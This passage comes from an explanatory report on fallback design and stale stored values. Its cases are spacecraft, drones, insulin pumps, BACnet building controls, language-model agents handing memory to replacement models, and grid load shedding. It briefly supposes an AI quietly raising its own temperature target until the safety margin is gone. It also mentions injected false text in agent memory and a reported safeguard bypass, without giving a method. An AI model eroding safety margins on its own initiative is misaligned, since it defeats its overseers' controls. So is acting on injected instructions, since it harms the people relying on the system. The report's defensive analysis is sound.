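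One misplaced correction had both triggered the fallback and damaged one of its settings. But the battery overheated because of how engineers had designed contingency mode, which, as NASA noted, didn't check that the spacecraft's orientation was thermally safe. Even with every setting correct, a real fault that put the spacecraft in the same orientation could have overheated the battery, although a correctly aimed antenna would have given controllers some chance to respond.

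The board found that the team had followed its procedures and that the procedures were inadequate. It thought someone should have reviewed the control settings periodically. NASA had reduced staff and budgets as it extended the mission, and the board judged that such cuts can increase risk, but it found no direct evidence that they caused this loss. Its draft recommendations included reviewing unusual changes to stored data more closely before uploading them. The June correction was such a change, and leaving the tiny difference alone would have been safer.

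### A drone on an old route

An MQ-9A, a military drone that crews fly by radio, crashed on 6 May 2017 after following an outdated route. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* explains that the drone stores an "emergency mission", a route it flies if it loses the command link. For most of a flight, a distant crew controls the drone by satellite. A local crew takes over for the landing and has to replace the stored route with its own.

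The local pilot selected the new route and sent it. The pilot's screen briefly showed that the route was transmitting, but the attempt failed, and the old route stayed in the drone's memory. Twenty minutes later, a second MQ-9A on the ground interfered with the drone's signal, and the crew could no longer see what the drone was doing. They cut the command link, as their emergency procedure required, so that the drone would fly its emergency route.

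The drone flew the distant crew's route, away from the airfield and with its transmitters disabled. The route included waypoints the distant crew had not deleted, and the drone didn't have enough fuel to visit them all and return. The distant crew couldn't take control either, because the local pilot had already switched off the drone's satellite modem. Local crews often did this early to get ahead on their checklists. The drone crashed 2 hours and 13 minutes after the crew lost its signal.

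A time limit on the stored route might not have prevented this. The route became unsuitable at the handover, so it should have expired then, whatever its age. Similarly, a sensor correction in the hall should expire when someone replaces the sensor.

Wrong stored values have caused simpler accidents with civilian drones. The AAIB, the UK's air accident investigator, recorded a case in Powys in which a drone flew its programmed route correctly but hit a tree because the programmed altitude was lower than some of the treetops. It also recorded a January 2025 case in which a wrongly configured setting triggered an automated return just as a drone touched down. The drone lifted off again and struck the ground.

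### Insulin pumps that lose their glucose readings

Makers of automated insulin pumps have designed different fallbacks for the same problem, the loss of glucose readings. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a program uses the readings to adjust the basal insulin, the steady background dose that a person needs apart from meals. Some of these programs also learn the user's habits, though not all the programs would count as AI. If the readings stop, the pump has to use stored data. The following comparison comes from a July 2026 table by ADCES, the US Association of Diabetes Care & Education Specialists.

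| Pump | What it uses when readings stop | What happens if they don't return |
|---|---|---|
| t:slim X2 and Mobi | Basal rates that the user programmed, after 20 minutes | It keeps using them |
| twiist | Basal rates that the user programmed, within 30 minutes | It keeps using them |
| MiniMed 780G | A rate set by its algorithm | It changes to programmed rates unless the user enters a blood glucose reading in time |
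| Omnipod 5 | A rate set by its algorithm, after 20 minutes | It keeps using that rate |
| iLet | Stored estimates of the user's needs, plus blood readings that the user enters | It stops delivering insulin after 72 hours |

Unlike a learned rate, a programmed rate stays the same until somebody edits it, so it can become outdated. On the t:slim, Mobi and twiist, ADCES lists the programmed rate among the settings that affect automatic dosing, so an outdated one may show up in everyday results. On the MiniMed 780G, it isn't among those settings, so a user can have good glucose control for a year while the programmed rate becomes badly wrong, and learn of the error only when the pump switches to it.

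The learned rate follows recent need more closely. The MiniMed 780G recalculates its basal estimate from total daily insulin every midnight, and the Omnipod 5 does so at each pod change. But a learned rate can carry over a recent mistake. If a sensor has read too high for two days, the pump has delivered too much insulin, and an estimate based on that history will be too high.

Medtronic's *Safe Basal*, an instruction page for the earlier MiniMed 770G, shows how one maker limited this risk. The pump used a constant rate based on past delivery for up to 90 minutes, then switched to manual mode if the problem persisted. It also used this rate when readings arrived but looked wrong, either because a blood reading the user entered differed from the sensor's by 35% or more, or because the algorithm had been at its maximum dose for four hours. After 90 minutes, however, the pump replaced a recent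 estimate with a programmed rate that might be much older.

An invented example shows how large the error can get. A user programmed a basal rate of 1.0 unit per hour a year ago but now needs only 0.7. The sensor fails at bedtime, and the pump delivers the programmed rate for eight hours. The excess is

(1.0 − 0.7) × 8 = 2.4 units

If each unit lowers the user's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the excess lowers it by 2.4 × 50 = 120 mg/dL, or 15 mg/dL per hour. Starting from 130 mg/dL, the user would reach 70, a common threshold for low blood sugar, in four hours. With a learned rate of 0.75 instead, the excess would be 0.4 units and glucose would fall by only 20 mg/dL.

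The calculation assumes that the person's insulin need and sensitivity stay constant all night. It also assumes that insulin acts at once, but insulin takes hours to act, so part of the effect would come after the eight hours. It leaves out food, exercise, the body's own release of glucose and anything the person does in response. The example shows how the error from an outdated setting builds up and isn't medical advice.

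### Old commands in building controls

Many buildings use BACnet, a standard set of rules by which controllers, sensors and programs exchange data. Several programs may try to set the same valve or temperature, so BACnet ranks their commands. ASHRAE (2025), the engineering society that publishes the standard, describes a list of 16 priorities for each such value, where 1 is the highest. Each program writes its command at one priority, and the equipment follows the highest-priority command. A program withdraws, or "relinquishes", its command by writing "Null" at the same priority, which empties that place in the list.

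If every place in the list is empty, the equipment uses a stored value named Relinquish_Default, as the OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* explains. Somebody has to enter this value, often years before the equipment uses it.

A program that crashes can't relinquish its last command, so the command stays in the list until another program or a person removes it. The normal result of losing an AI is therefore "hold last value" with no time limit. Suppose the invented hall's AI writes a water temperature at priority 10, the older rules write at 16, and technicians write at 8 during repairs.

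| Situation | Priority 8 | Priority 10 | Priority 16 | Relinquish_Default | Water temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is in control | Empty | 22 °C | 18 °C | 12 °C | 22 °C |
| The AI has crashed | Empty | 22 °C | 18 °C | 12 °C | 22 °C |
| A monitor clears the AI's command | Empty | Empty | 18 °C | 12 °C | 18 °C |
| The older rules have also relinquished | Empty | Empty | Empty | 12 °C | 12 °C |
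| A technician forgot to clear a command | 20 °C | 22 °C | 18 °C | 12 °C | 20 °C |

In the second row, the older rules are running and sending the right command, but it has no effect. A display that shows only whether the fallback is running would not reveal the problem. The hall therefore needs an on-site monitor that writes Null at priority 10 to clear the command there after the AI's heartbeats stop. The hall's specification holds the water temperature for 10 minutes, so the monitor would wait that long before writing Null.

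The fourth row gives 12 °C because a contractor entered that value for the previous chillers. The hall's plausibility check would reject 12 °C as a command, but it examines only incoming messages, and this number was already stored in the equipment. In the last row, the forgotten command overrides both the AI and its fallback. Schneider Electric's support article *How to Relinquish a BACnet point/value at a given priority* (2018) describes this problem, in which a schedule can't change a value because another process set it at a higher priority and hasn't relinquished it.

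Programs also need distinct priorities. If the AI and the older rules both write at priority 10, each overwrites the other's command, and clearing one clears both. A program that doesn't specify a priority gets 16, the lowest. A fallback left at this default would work in a test with an empty list but fail when the AI's last command was still in force.

BACnet equipment can record the source of the current value in a property that ASHRAE specifies must read "None" when Relinquish_Default is in use. An operator could set an alarm for "None". Another property, Last_Command_Time, records when control of the value last changed, not when the command now in force arrived, as ASHRAE (2020) makes clear in a correction to the standard. If a technician relinquishes a command at three o'clock today and the value returns to one that the AI sent in March, Last_Command_Time shows three o'clock today. A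 program that checks the age of a command should instead read Command_Time_Array, which keeps a time for each priority, or it may mistake an old command for a new one.

### Safeguards for stored values

The accidents suggest what to save alongside a number. The following record is for one sensor correction in the invented hall.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Add 0.8 °C |
| Applies to | Sensor 12, by serial number |
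| Origin | The plant engineer, on 3 September, after a comparison with a reference thermometer |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or when anyone replaces or moves the sensor |
| Live check | The corrected reading is within 1 °C of the average of the two nearest sensors |
| If the check fails | Ignore sensor 12, use the warmer of its neighbours and alert the engineer |

Recording where each stored setting came from lets an engineer judge it years later, since a value such as 18 °C could have come from a calculation, a manual for different equipment or a guess. The record should also distinguish values that a person entered from those that the AI learned, because learned values may depend on other things the AI was doing at the time.

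An integrity check detects corruption. The usual method is a checksum, a number that a program calculates from the data and stores with it. If the program later calculates a different number, something has changed. The checksum has to cover each value's label as well as the value itself. In a toy version that only adds numbers, the value 18 stored under label 7 has a checksum of 25. If the 18 turns up under label 9, the sum is 27, and the program rejects it. A checksum of the value alone would still be 18, so the program would accept the misplaced value. Real checksums use more complicated arithmetic because simple sums miss too many errors. Even these can't detect stale data, or a number that someone typed wrongly before the program calculated the checksum.

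Read-back means retrieving what the receiving equipment now has in memory. The MQ-9A's pilot had only a message about transmission, which couldn't show whether the route had arrived. If the drone had returned its stored route and the ground station had compared it with the one the pilot selected, the crew would have had 20 minutes to resend the selected route.

Simple read-back can miss a write to the wrong address, as Mars Global Surveyor illustrates. If operators read back the same wrong address, they get the number they sent, and the update appears to have worked. They can test the update better by reading the setting by name, through whatever route the fallback will use to find it. They can also compare the full memory before and after the change, which would have revealed that the June correction had altered values it wasn't supposed to touch. A full readout takes time over a slow link,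 but most buildings could do one after every update.

Even a perfect record may be out of date, so the fallback should check each important value against a live measurement before relying on it. The drone could have compared the fuel on board with the fuel its stored route required. A spacecraft entering a stored position can measure the temperature of its batteries and turn again if one gets too hot. These checks need information that doesn't come from the same memory. In the hall, comparing sensor 12 with its two neighbours won't reveal an error that someone made when calibrating all three.

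Moving gradually to a stored value limits the damage if the value is wrong. *Systems and Methods for Transitioning from Automated Insulin Delivery* (Harris and Lu, 2022), a patent application by the pump maker Tandem, proposes this for insulin pumps that lose their sensor. The pump would move over time from its last automatic rate to the stored one, and could move faster if the risks of high and low glucose are both small. It could estimate these risks from the last glucose reading, the trend, and whether the algorithm had recently been delivering more or less than the stored rate. The application doesn't show that any pump on sale works this way.

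Suppose the pump in the invented example ramps steadily from 0.7 to 1.0 units per hour over four hours. The excess averages 0.15 units per hour during the ramp, or 0.6 units in total, and the remaining four hours add 1.2 units. The user gets 1.8 excess units by morning instead of 2.4. The ramp delays the harm by two hours but doesn't correct the stored rate, so it is useful mainly if someone notices the alarm in that time. Like any gradual transfer, it is a poor choice if the last automatic command was wrong.

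### How long to trust a stored value

For a last reading, an engineer can calculate a time limit. Let e be the largest error that the fallback can tolerate and r the fastest rate at which the real quantity can change. The reading is good enough for

T = e / r

In the invented hall, the air warms by 1 °C a minute if all cooling stops. If the fallback can tolerate an error of 2 °C, a temperature reading is usable for 2 minutes. With three quarters of the cooling still working, the hall warms by 0.25 °C a minute, and a reading is usable for 8 minutes. Airbus chose 1.2 seconds by similar reasoning, based on how quickly the angle could change during a manoeuvre.

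The shortest expiry time isn't always the safest. If the hall's sensors report every 5 minutes and each reading expires after 2, the fallback has no valid temperature for 3 minutes out of every 5. No time limit can solve this problem. Either the sensors have to report more often or the fallback needs a way to tolerate larger errors, such as a spare chiller that is already running.

Presets and learned summaries don't change at a known rate, so their expiry limits depend on judgement and on events such as repairs. An expired preset can still be the best number available, so the fallback should respond to the expiry by alerting someone and using wider safety margins, and delete the number only when it has a better one.

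Having no stored value can be worse than having an old one. During a police search in Oxfordshire in April 2021, a pilot tried to use a drone's return-to-home function, but the drone couldn't return. The AAIB found that it hadn't acquired a satellite signal before the flight and so had no record of where it had taken off. It lost its connection and drifted in the wind, and searchers found it undamaged the next day about 5 kilometres away. A manually entered position, even one a hundred metres out, would probably have been more useful than none, though an old home point from another town could have sent the drone much further off.

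In the insulin example, if the pump stopped instead of using the outdated rate, the user would miss 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 units in eight hours. By the same rough arithmetic, their blood glucose would rise by 280 mg/dL, whereas the outdated rate caused a fall of 120 mg/dL. Any stored rate between 0 and 1.4 units per hour is closer to the right dose than delivering nothing, but the direction of the error also matters. A severe low can make a sleeping person lose consciousness, while missing insulin usually takes longer to become dangerous. A designer should therefore prefer a stored rate that is somewhat too low to one that is too high by the same amount, but should not assume that stopping is safe.

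The iLet's 72-hour limit is easier to justify because the user has to keep entering blood readings, so the pump doesn't run unattended on old estimates for three days. At the limit, the pump displays recent daily insulin amounts, which can help the user plan injections. ADCES stresses that users need a backup plan for getting insulin if the sensor is out for longer. Stopping is acceptable only if the user has that plan and the supplies to carry it out.

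Each time limit therefore needs a next step that works without the expired value. In the hall, a temperature reading might be valid for 2 minutes. After that, the fallback would use the highest reading from nearby sensors. If no sensor was reporting, it would run the fans at their preset high speed and start every available chiller, which wastes electricity but doesn't require a temperature reading. When readings return, the fallback should accept them only after several in a row are consistent with one another and with at least one other sensor.

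## Replacement models and the memory they inherit

A language-model agent plans in words and acts through software tools. It stores sentences as well as numbers, and the model that replaces it has to interpret those sentences. Suppose such an agent controls the ventilation in an office building, books repairs and answers messages from staff.

### What outlasts the model

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. A surrounding program stores the agent's records and puts the relevant ones into each new request, so replacing the model leaves all the records in place.

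| What remains | Example in the office building | What can go wrong under a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | "Ventilation off in zone 3 until repair ends" | The repair has ended |
| Conversation summary | "Staff on floor 2 are cold" | The summary omits that only one person complained |
| Searchable memory | 400 past observations and requests | A search finds an old entry but misses its correction |
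| Queued tasks | Order 40 air filters | The old model placed the order but didn't mark the task as done |
| Scheduled jobs | Air the building at 05:00 | The job names a model that no longer exists |
| Permissions | The agent can unlock doors | Engineers granted this after testing a different model |

Notes, summaries and searchable memory have no effect until a model reads them. Queued tasks and scheduled jobs can start without a model reading them, and a permission works for any model the program connects.

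When a conversation grows too long for a model to read at once, the program replaces the older part with a summary. OpenAI offers to handle this and recovery after failures through its Agents API, a service for building agents (OpenAI, 2026). An operator who uses such a service should check whether they can export the summaries, because a replacement model from another supplier may not have access to them.

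### Routing a request to another model

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how the company passes work between its Claude models. Several of them run with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous, and a blocked request can go to another model. If the building's agent uses Claude Fable 5 and the operator has turned this fallback on, the sequence is as follows:

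1. The agent's program sends Fable 5 its instructions, the conversation so far, the notes it has retrieved and a list of tools.
2. A classifier blocks the request.
3. Anthropic's service sends the same request to the model it recommends for that type of block, or to the first of up to three models that the operator has named.
4. The replacement answers, and the response names it.
5. For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation normally go straight to the replacement.

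Stored memory can cause the switchover. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. They could therefore block a request about ventilation because the memory contains a technician's harmless note about weak passwords on the door controllers. In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation then stays on the replacement model until the user switches back, and the same content may trigger another block.

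The apps switch models by default, but developers who build their own agents have to turn the fallback on. Without it, a blocked request produces a normal response labeled as a refusal. A monitor that checks only for error messages would miss the refusal.

This fallback also doesn't cover outages, so if Fable 5 is overloaded or its server fails, Anthropic returns the error without trying another model. If the replacement is overloaded, the operator gets the original refusal, so Anthropic advises operators to reserve enough capacity on the replacement for the refusals they expect. The setting also may not work everywhere. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, ignores it and gives a warning when it connects to Claude through Bedrock, Vertex or Azure, the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

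A block can also come partway through an answer. If the answer is arriving piece by piece, the replacement continues from the text Fable 5 has already produced, but it doesn't receive Fable 5's reasoning or unfinished tool requests. If the answer was to arrive all at once, the replacement starts again without the partial text.

Suppose Fable 5 is blocked after writing "Closing the damper in zone 3" (a damper is a flap that controls the air in a duct). The replacement receives this sentence but not the tool request, and may assume that the damper is closed when it is still open. Or, if the building's program carried out the request as soon as it arrived, the replacement has no record of this and may assume that the damper is open when it is closed. The program should wait for a complete answer before it uses any tool, and the replacement should check the damper's position before it continues.

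When the replacement is a fixed script, most of the memory becomes useless. A script that runs the ventilation from 07:00 to 19:00 can't read a note saying that a technician is still working in the zone 3 duct, so it starts the fan at 07:00 anyway. Any restriction on the script has to be stored as a setting it can read, such as "zone 3 enabled: no". But a false sentence in the notes can't change what the script does.

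### When a supplier withdraws the model

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to the model. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The suspension also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available only to selected partners.

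An operator whose agent depended on Fable 5 lost access to the model on a Friday evening with no notice, although the building, the network and the model were all working. Anthropic's other models stayed available, but the company didn't say in its statement that it was moving customers to any particular one.

For some customers, an intermediary chose the replacement model. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) reports that the company, whose platform runs AI agents for websites, had automatically moved agents from Fable 5 to an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, those agents stayed on Opus 4.8 unless customers switched them back. An operator who had missed both announcements could have gone on believing that Fable 5 was running their agents.

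Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. The government had acted on a report of a way around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, and blocked requests went to the replacement model, Opus 4.8. Some returning users were therefore likely to get answers from Opus 4.8 more often than before the suspension. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* now labels the model "Legacy", and the company has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 (*Claude Fable 5.2*).

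A supplier can also restrict what a model does without withdrawing it. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters that let its most advanced models run code or use tools. In September it announced another pause of tool use by its most capable models. The summer pause applied to OpenAI's own research, but under a similar restriction, a customer's agent could still answer questions but would be unable to move a damper. It might still send a heartbeat after every decision, so the monitor also needs to check that the equipment responds.

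It is unclear how long the September pause lasted. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes OpenAI's announcements, records that OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model that can operate a computer, on 26 October. Terra is one of OpenAI's cheaper models, so its release doesn't show whether the most capable ones had regained access to their tools.

Retirement is slower and usually permanent. On 14 October, OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and its coding agent, Codex. Developers could still use the model through the API, the interface through which other programs send it requests. The notice that Releasebot reproduces doesn't name a replacement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes the later line-up but doesn't mention GPT-5.5. In that line-up, users who had selected "Latest" move to GPT-6, while those who had chosen GPT-5.6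 Sol by name stay on it.

When OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 in October, users' old chats probably moved to a newer model automatically. After GPT-5.1's retirement in March, existing chats had continued on the corresponding newer models. OpenAI had warned in an earlier help page that answers may differ when a user continues an old chat on a newer model. On 30 October, OpenAI said that approved life-science customers could keep using one version of GPT-5.5, called GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research.

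Some users had lost GPT-5.5 before its official retirement. In the forum thread *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, a user called ShaggyBeats complained that the medium setting now ran a more expensive model, without warning. A reply confirmed that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken over the medium and higher settings on eligible plans. A model can also lose tools while keeping its name. In May, OpenAI removed Canvas, a workspace for editing documents and code, from GPT-5.5, so a saved task that relied on Canvas would have needed changing.

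Scheduled work needs more attention than chats. Before GPT-5.4 left Codex on 31 August, OpenAI's *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes, recommended replacements and told users to update saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks that named the old model. In the office building, the job that airs the rooms at 05:00 might name a model that is due to be retired. Someone has to find that job before the retirement date, or the rooms will be stuffy the next morning and the cause won't be obvious.

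Operators can avoid this failure by choosing a label such as "latest" instead of an exact model name, but then the model can change without anyone at the building choosing to change it. For an agent that controls equipment, an exact name is usually better if a fallback starts when the name stops working. In either case, the program should log which model produced each command, as Inspect does for each response.

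### The note about zone 3

On Monday, a contractor starts repairing a duct in the office building. The agent turns off the fan and writes the note "ventilation off in zone 3 until repair ends". On Tuesday, the supplier withdraws the model. The contractor finishes on Wednesday afternoon. A replacement model takes over on Thursday at 07:00, finds the fan off and reads the note.

The note doesn't show whether the repair has ended. The replacement has no memory of the contractor, and the stationary fan seems to confirm that the work is still going on, so leaving the fan off is a reasonable but mistaken response to the note.

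At 09:00, 20 people start work in the zone, which contains 300 cubic metres of air. Each person breathes out about 18 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. If no fresh air gets in, the concentration rises by

20 × 18 / 300,000 = 0.0012, or 1,200 parts per million (ppm), each hour

Starting from 450 ppm, the air passes 1,000 ppm, a common sign of poor ventilation, in about 28 minutes. Shortly before one o'clock it passes 5,000 ppm, a widely used workplace limit for average exposure over eight hours. Air leaking through doors and windows would slow the rise. People would probably feel tired and complain well before the air reached 5,000 ppm, but the replacement could answer each complaint by citing the repair.

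Ignoring the note could be worse, because starting the fan could injure the contractor if they were still inside the duct on Thursday. The contractor should therefore lock the fan's power switch off, so that nobody's safety depends on a note or on how a model reads it.

A better record would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Keep the zone 3 fan off |
| Reason | A contractor is working inside the duct |
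| Author | The agent, at the request of the facilities manager, on Monday at 09:10 |
| Expiry | Wednesday at 18:00, then check before changing anything |
| Live check | The repair order is closed and the fan's power switch is unlocked |
| If the check fails or gives no answer | Leave the fan off, move staff out of zone 3 and call the manager |

The comparison below adds the expiry date, the author and the live check one at a time. It assumes the fan has no lock and that an expiry date without any check cancels the instruction.

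| What the note includes | If the repair ended on Wednesday | If the repair runs until Friday |
|---|---|---|
| The original text only | The fan stays off, and the air gets stale | The fan stays off, as it should |
| An expiry date | The fan starts on Thursday, as it should | The fan starts with the contractor in the duct |
| An expiry date and an author | The replacement asks the manager, and the fan starts when she replies | The manager replies that work is continuing, and the fan stays off |
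| An expiry date, an author and a live check | The fan starts at 07:00 | The fan stays off |

The expiry date alone corrects one mistake but creates a more dangerous one. When an instruction expires, the replacement should check whether it still applies, not simply do the opposite. The recorded author gives the replacement someone to ask, although the answer could take hours if she is on holiday. The live check is fastest but depends on the contractor closing the repair order. If he forgets, the fan stays off, and the first sign of a problem would be a carbon dioxide sensor reading.

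Summaries can undo these precautions. Suppose the program shortens Monday's conversation to "zone 3 has no ventilation". A temporary instruction now looks like a permanent fact about the building. Later models may plan around it, for example by advising staff not to use the zone. Correcting the original note won't fix the summary, so the program should store current restrictions in a separate list that it never summarises.

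### False and malicious entries

A note can also be wrong from the start. The old model may have misread a sensor, or guessed at the cause of a fault and saved the guess as a fact. An outsider may have put false text into an email, document or web page that the agent later summarised in its notes. Replacing the model doesn't remove these errors, and the replacement may be less likely than the original to notice them because it never saw the source.

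*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* reports that agents working from corrupted evidence rarely recovered in its tests, even after a monitor had detected the problem. The tests didn't hand the task to another model. A replacement might question the evidence more readily, but it would still start from the same corrupted record.

False entries in searchable memory are hard to find because the agent retrieves them only occasionally. Suppose one false entry turns up in 2% of requests, independently each time, and the agent makes 50 requests a day. A test of 20 requests will miss the entry with probability

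0.98²⁰ = 0.67, or about two times in three

In normal use, however, the chance that it turns up at least once in a day is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Over a week, the chance is more than 99%. Staff should therefore search the stored entries as well as test the agent's answers.

The most useful protection is a record of where each entry came from, which the program writes and the model can't edit. An email that claims to come from the facilities manager doesn't carry the manager's authority just because it says so. The program can let the agent use outside text as information but require confirmation from an authorised person before the agent treats it as an instruction. Anthropic's classifiers are designed to detect specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, so they wouldn't be expected to stop a false note about a fan.

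When staff find a false entry, they also need to find what came from it. If it arrived on 3 May, any summary, task or schedule that the agent created after that date may repeat it. Staff can trace the copies if the origin of each entry was recorded. Otherwise, they may have to review everything since 3 May or restore an older copy of the memory, which would also lose the correct entries made since then.

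### Actions that happen twice

Suppose the agent orders 40 air filters and stops before it marks the task as done. Its replacement finds the task in the queue and orders another 40. A replacement can also repeat a command to a machine. If the task is "raise the temperature by 2 °C" and the room was at 20 °C, carrying it out twice gives 24 °C instead of 22 °C.

Writing each task as the result it should achieve avoids many of these mistakes. "Set the temperature to 22 °C" has the same effect however often an agent carries it out. That doesn't work for orders and messages, so each one needs a unique number, and the receiving system should refuse a number it has already processed. The replacement has to reuse the original number, because the supplier's computer will treat an order with a new number as a separate purchase.

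Two models can also work through the same queue at once. Anthropic warns developers that its routing may try the original model again at any time, even within the hour. The building's program should therefore assign each task to one model at a time and refuse commands for that task from any other model.

### How much memory to pass on

Suppose the office agent has stored 400 entries and 20 of them are wrong. Only 40 of the entries affect equipment, permissions or people's safety. A person who spends one minute on each entry would need 6 hours and 40 minutes to review everything, but only 40 minutes to review those 40.

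| | All memory | A reviewed subset | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | None | 40 minutes | None |
| Wrong entries passed on | 20 | Any that the reviewer misses | None |
| Correct entries lost | None | Up to 360 | 380 |
| Zone 3 | Follows the outdated note | Follows the corrected record | Starts the fan, whether or not anyone is in the duct |

Starting a replacement model with no memory is suitable when sensors show everything it needs, or when it only has to hold the building at fixed settings for an hour. It is unsafe when the memory contains restrictions that no sensor can detect. Passing on the full memory causes the least interruption and is reasonable when models from the same supplier alternate during one conversation, but the replacement also inherits every mistake in it.

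A reviewed subset is probably the best choice for most buildings, provided it is prepared in advance. After the order of 12 June, nobody had 40 minutes to spare before Fable 5 stopped. The facilities manager could keep a short handover file of current restrictions, unfinished work and known sensor faults, and review it every week and after every repair. The replacement would start with that file. It could search the other entries but would treat them as unconfirmed. If the withdrawal is permanent, staff can review the rest over the following weeks.

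Operators can test the choice on a simulated building where they know which memory entries are wrong. They would give the replacement the same situations with all the memory, with the subset and with none, then count the harmful or unnecessary actions in each case. Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so each situation needs many runs. Even after 30 runs without an error, the true error rate could be almost 10%, because at that rate about one in twenty sets of 30 runs would contain no errors.

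### Reduced permissions

An agent's permissions usually belong to its account, so a replacement can receive all of them as soon as it connects. Engineers may have let the original model unlock doors after months of good results, but those results are weak evidence about a different model. The replacement should start with fewer permissions. For example, it could adjust fans and dampers within fixed limits, while a person approves purchases, changes to door locks and any deletion of stored notes.

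Cutting too many permissions can also cause harm. A replacement that can read the carbon dioxide sensor but can't start the fan is useless as a fallback at night, when nobody is there to approve its requests. The operator should check that the replacement has permission for every function in the fallback's specification, including permission to undo the original's last action.

To apply different permissions to different models, the building's program has to know which model is responding. With Anthropic's fallback, if an answer arrives piece by piece and is blocked partway through, the start of the response still lists the original model, and the replacement's name appears where it takes over. In the following hour, responses that go directly to the replacement list its name at the start but contain no handover marker. A program would give the replacement the original's permissions in the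 first case if it checked only the start of the response, and in the second if it checked only for the marker. It is safer for the program to wait for the complete response and identify the model that finished it before deciding which of its commands to carry out.

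## How fallbacks drift and how to find out

A fallback that works when engineers install it may fail a year later. It drifts when someone edits it, when the environment changes, or when the governing AI moves the operation to conditions the fallback can't handle. An edit leaves a trace that engineers can look for. The other two causes don't alter the fallback's program or settings, so engineers can find out that it no longer works only by checking it against current conditions.

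### When the environment changes

The Australian electricity grid provides an example without AI. If a power station or a major line fails, demand can exceed supply, and the grid's frequency falls. Relays then automatically disconnect groups of customers until supply and demand balance, a process called under-frequency load shedding. The scheme assumes that each group uses more electricity than it produces, but on a sunny day a suburb with many rooftop solar panels may produce more than it uses. The *Power System Frequency Risk Review* (2022), from Australia's energy market operator, AEMO, warns that emergency schemes designed to disconnect load now also disconnect generation, which in some cases makes the disturbance worse.

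In an invented example, the scheme covers ten suburbs that each use 10 MW in the evening, so disconnecting them all relieves the grid of 100 MW. At noon, six of the suburbs use 6 MW each and the other four export 5 MW each. Disconnecting all ten then removes 36 MW of demand and 20 MW of supply, which relieves the grid of only 16 MW, even though every relay works as designed.

South Australia lost its connection to the rest of the grid about once every two years over a decade, according to *Distributed PV Integration*, an article from ESIG, an association of power-system engineers. Such emergencies are too rare for operators to learn about drift from them, so they have to measure it. AEMO's *Adapting and managing Under Frequency Load Shedding at times of low demand* lists a 2021 report, updated in 2023, on how much net load Victoria's scheme could still disconnect.

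Relays that disarm themselves while a suburb is exporting power would raise the relief in the example from 16 MW to 36 MW, still far below 100 MW. *Dynamic modelling of coordinated UFLS and DER shedding* (2026) reports that the rollout of these relays has begun. According to ESIG, operators in South Australia are also adding new loads to the scheme, and they limit imports from neighbouring states when they know the scheme can't shed enough load. The import limits keep the grid within conditions that its weakened fallback can handle. The operator of an AI could likewise narrow the AI's permitted range until someone repairs the fallback.

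Waymo's remote confirmation checks are an example that does involve AI. The company introduced them when it had fewer cars, but by the time of the San Francisco power cut its fleet had grown to more than 2,500, according to Insurance Journal. Waymo said afterwards that it was refining the checks to match its current scale.

### How an AI can use up the cooling margin

In the invented server hall, the time to harm is 8 minutes if all cooling stops at 24 °C, and the fallback needs 6 minutes to detect the loss, take control and bring a standby chiller to full output. Suppose the AI finds that a warmer hall uses less energy and raises the temperature to 27 °C. The time to harm is now

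t = 60 × (32 − 27) / 1 = 300 seconds, or 5 minutes

The chiller reaches full output a minute too late, although nobody has touched the fallback.

| Hall temperature | Time to harm | Time left after the fallback's 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 °C | 8 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 25 °C | 7 minutes | 1 minute |
| 26 °C | 6 minutes | None |
| 27 °C | 5 minutes | The fallback is 1 minute late |

An AI that adjusts its own targets could make this change gradually. At a quarter of a degree a month, the margin would be gone after eight months and the hall would reach 27 °C after a year. No single step would look dangerous, and energy bills would fall all year.

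Two changes that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination. If the heat load grows to 1.2 MW while the hall stays at 24 °C, the time to harm is 6 minutes 40 seconds. If the temperature rises to 25 °C while the load stays at 1 MW, it is 7 minutes. The fallback acts in time in either case. If both changes happen, the time to harm is 60 × 7 / 1.2 = 350 seconds, or 5 minutes 50 seconds, and the fallback acts too late. An engineer who checked each change only against the original conditions would have approved both.

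The monitor can avoid this by calculating the margin continuously from live readings. If F is the time the fallback needs, the margin is

M = C × (limit − present temperature) / P − F

An alarm could sound when M falls below one minute, and the AI's limits could exclude any setting that would bring M to zero. The calculation uses two stored values, C and F, which also drift. New server racks change the hall's heat capacity, and a worn chiller may need six minutes to reach full output instead of five. Somebody therefore has to remeasure both values from time to time.

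### SOHO: an edit that disabled the fallback

On 25 June 1998, operators lost contact with SOHO, a spacecraft launched by NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) in 1995 to study the Sun. People, rather than an AI, operated SOHO by sending it prepared sequences of commands. An edit to one of those sequences disabled part of its fallback, which could also happen to a fallback behind an AI. In their joint investigation report, NASA/ESA (1998) concluded that errors on the ground caused the loss and that nothing on board had malfunctioned.

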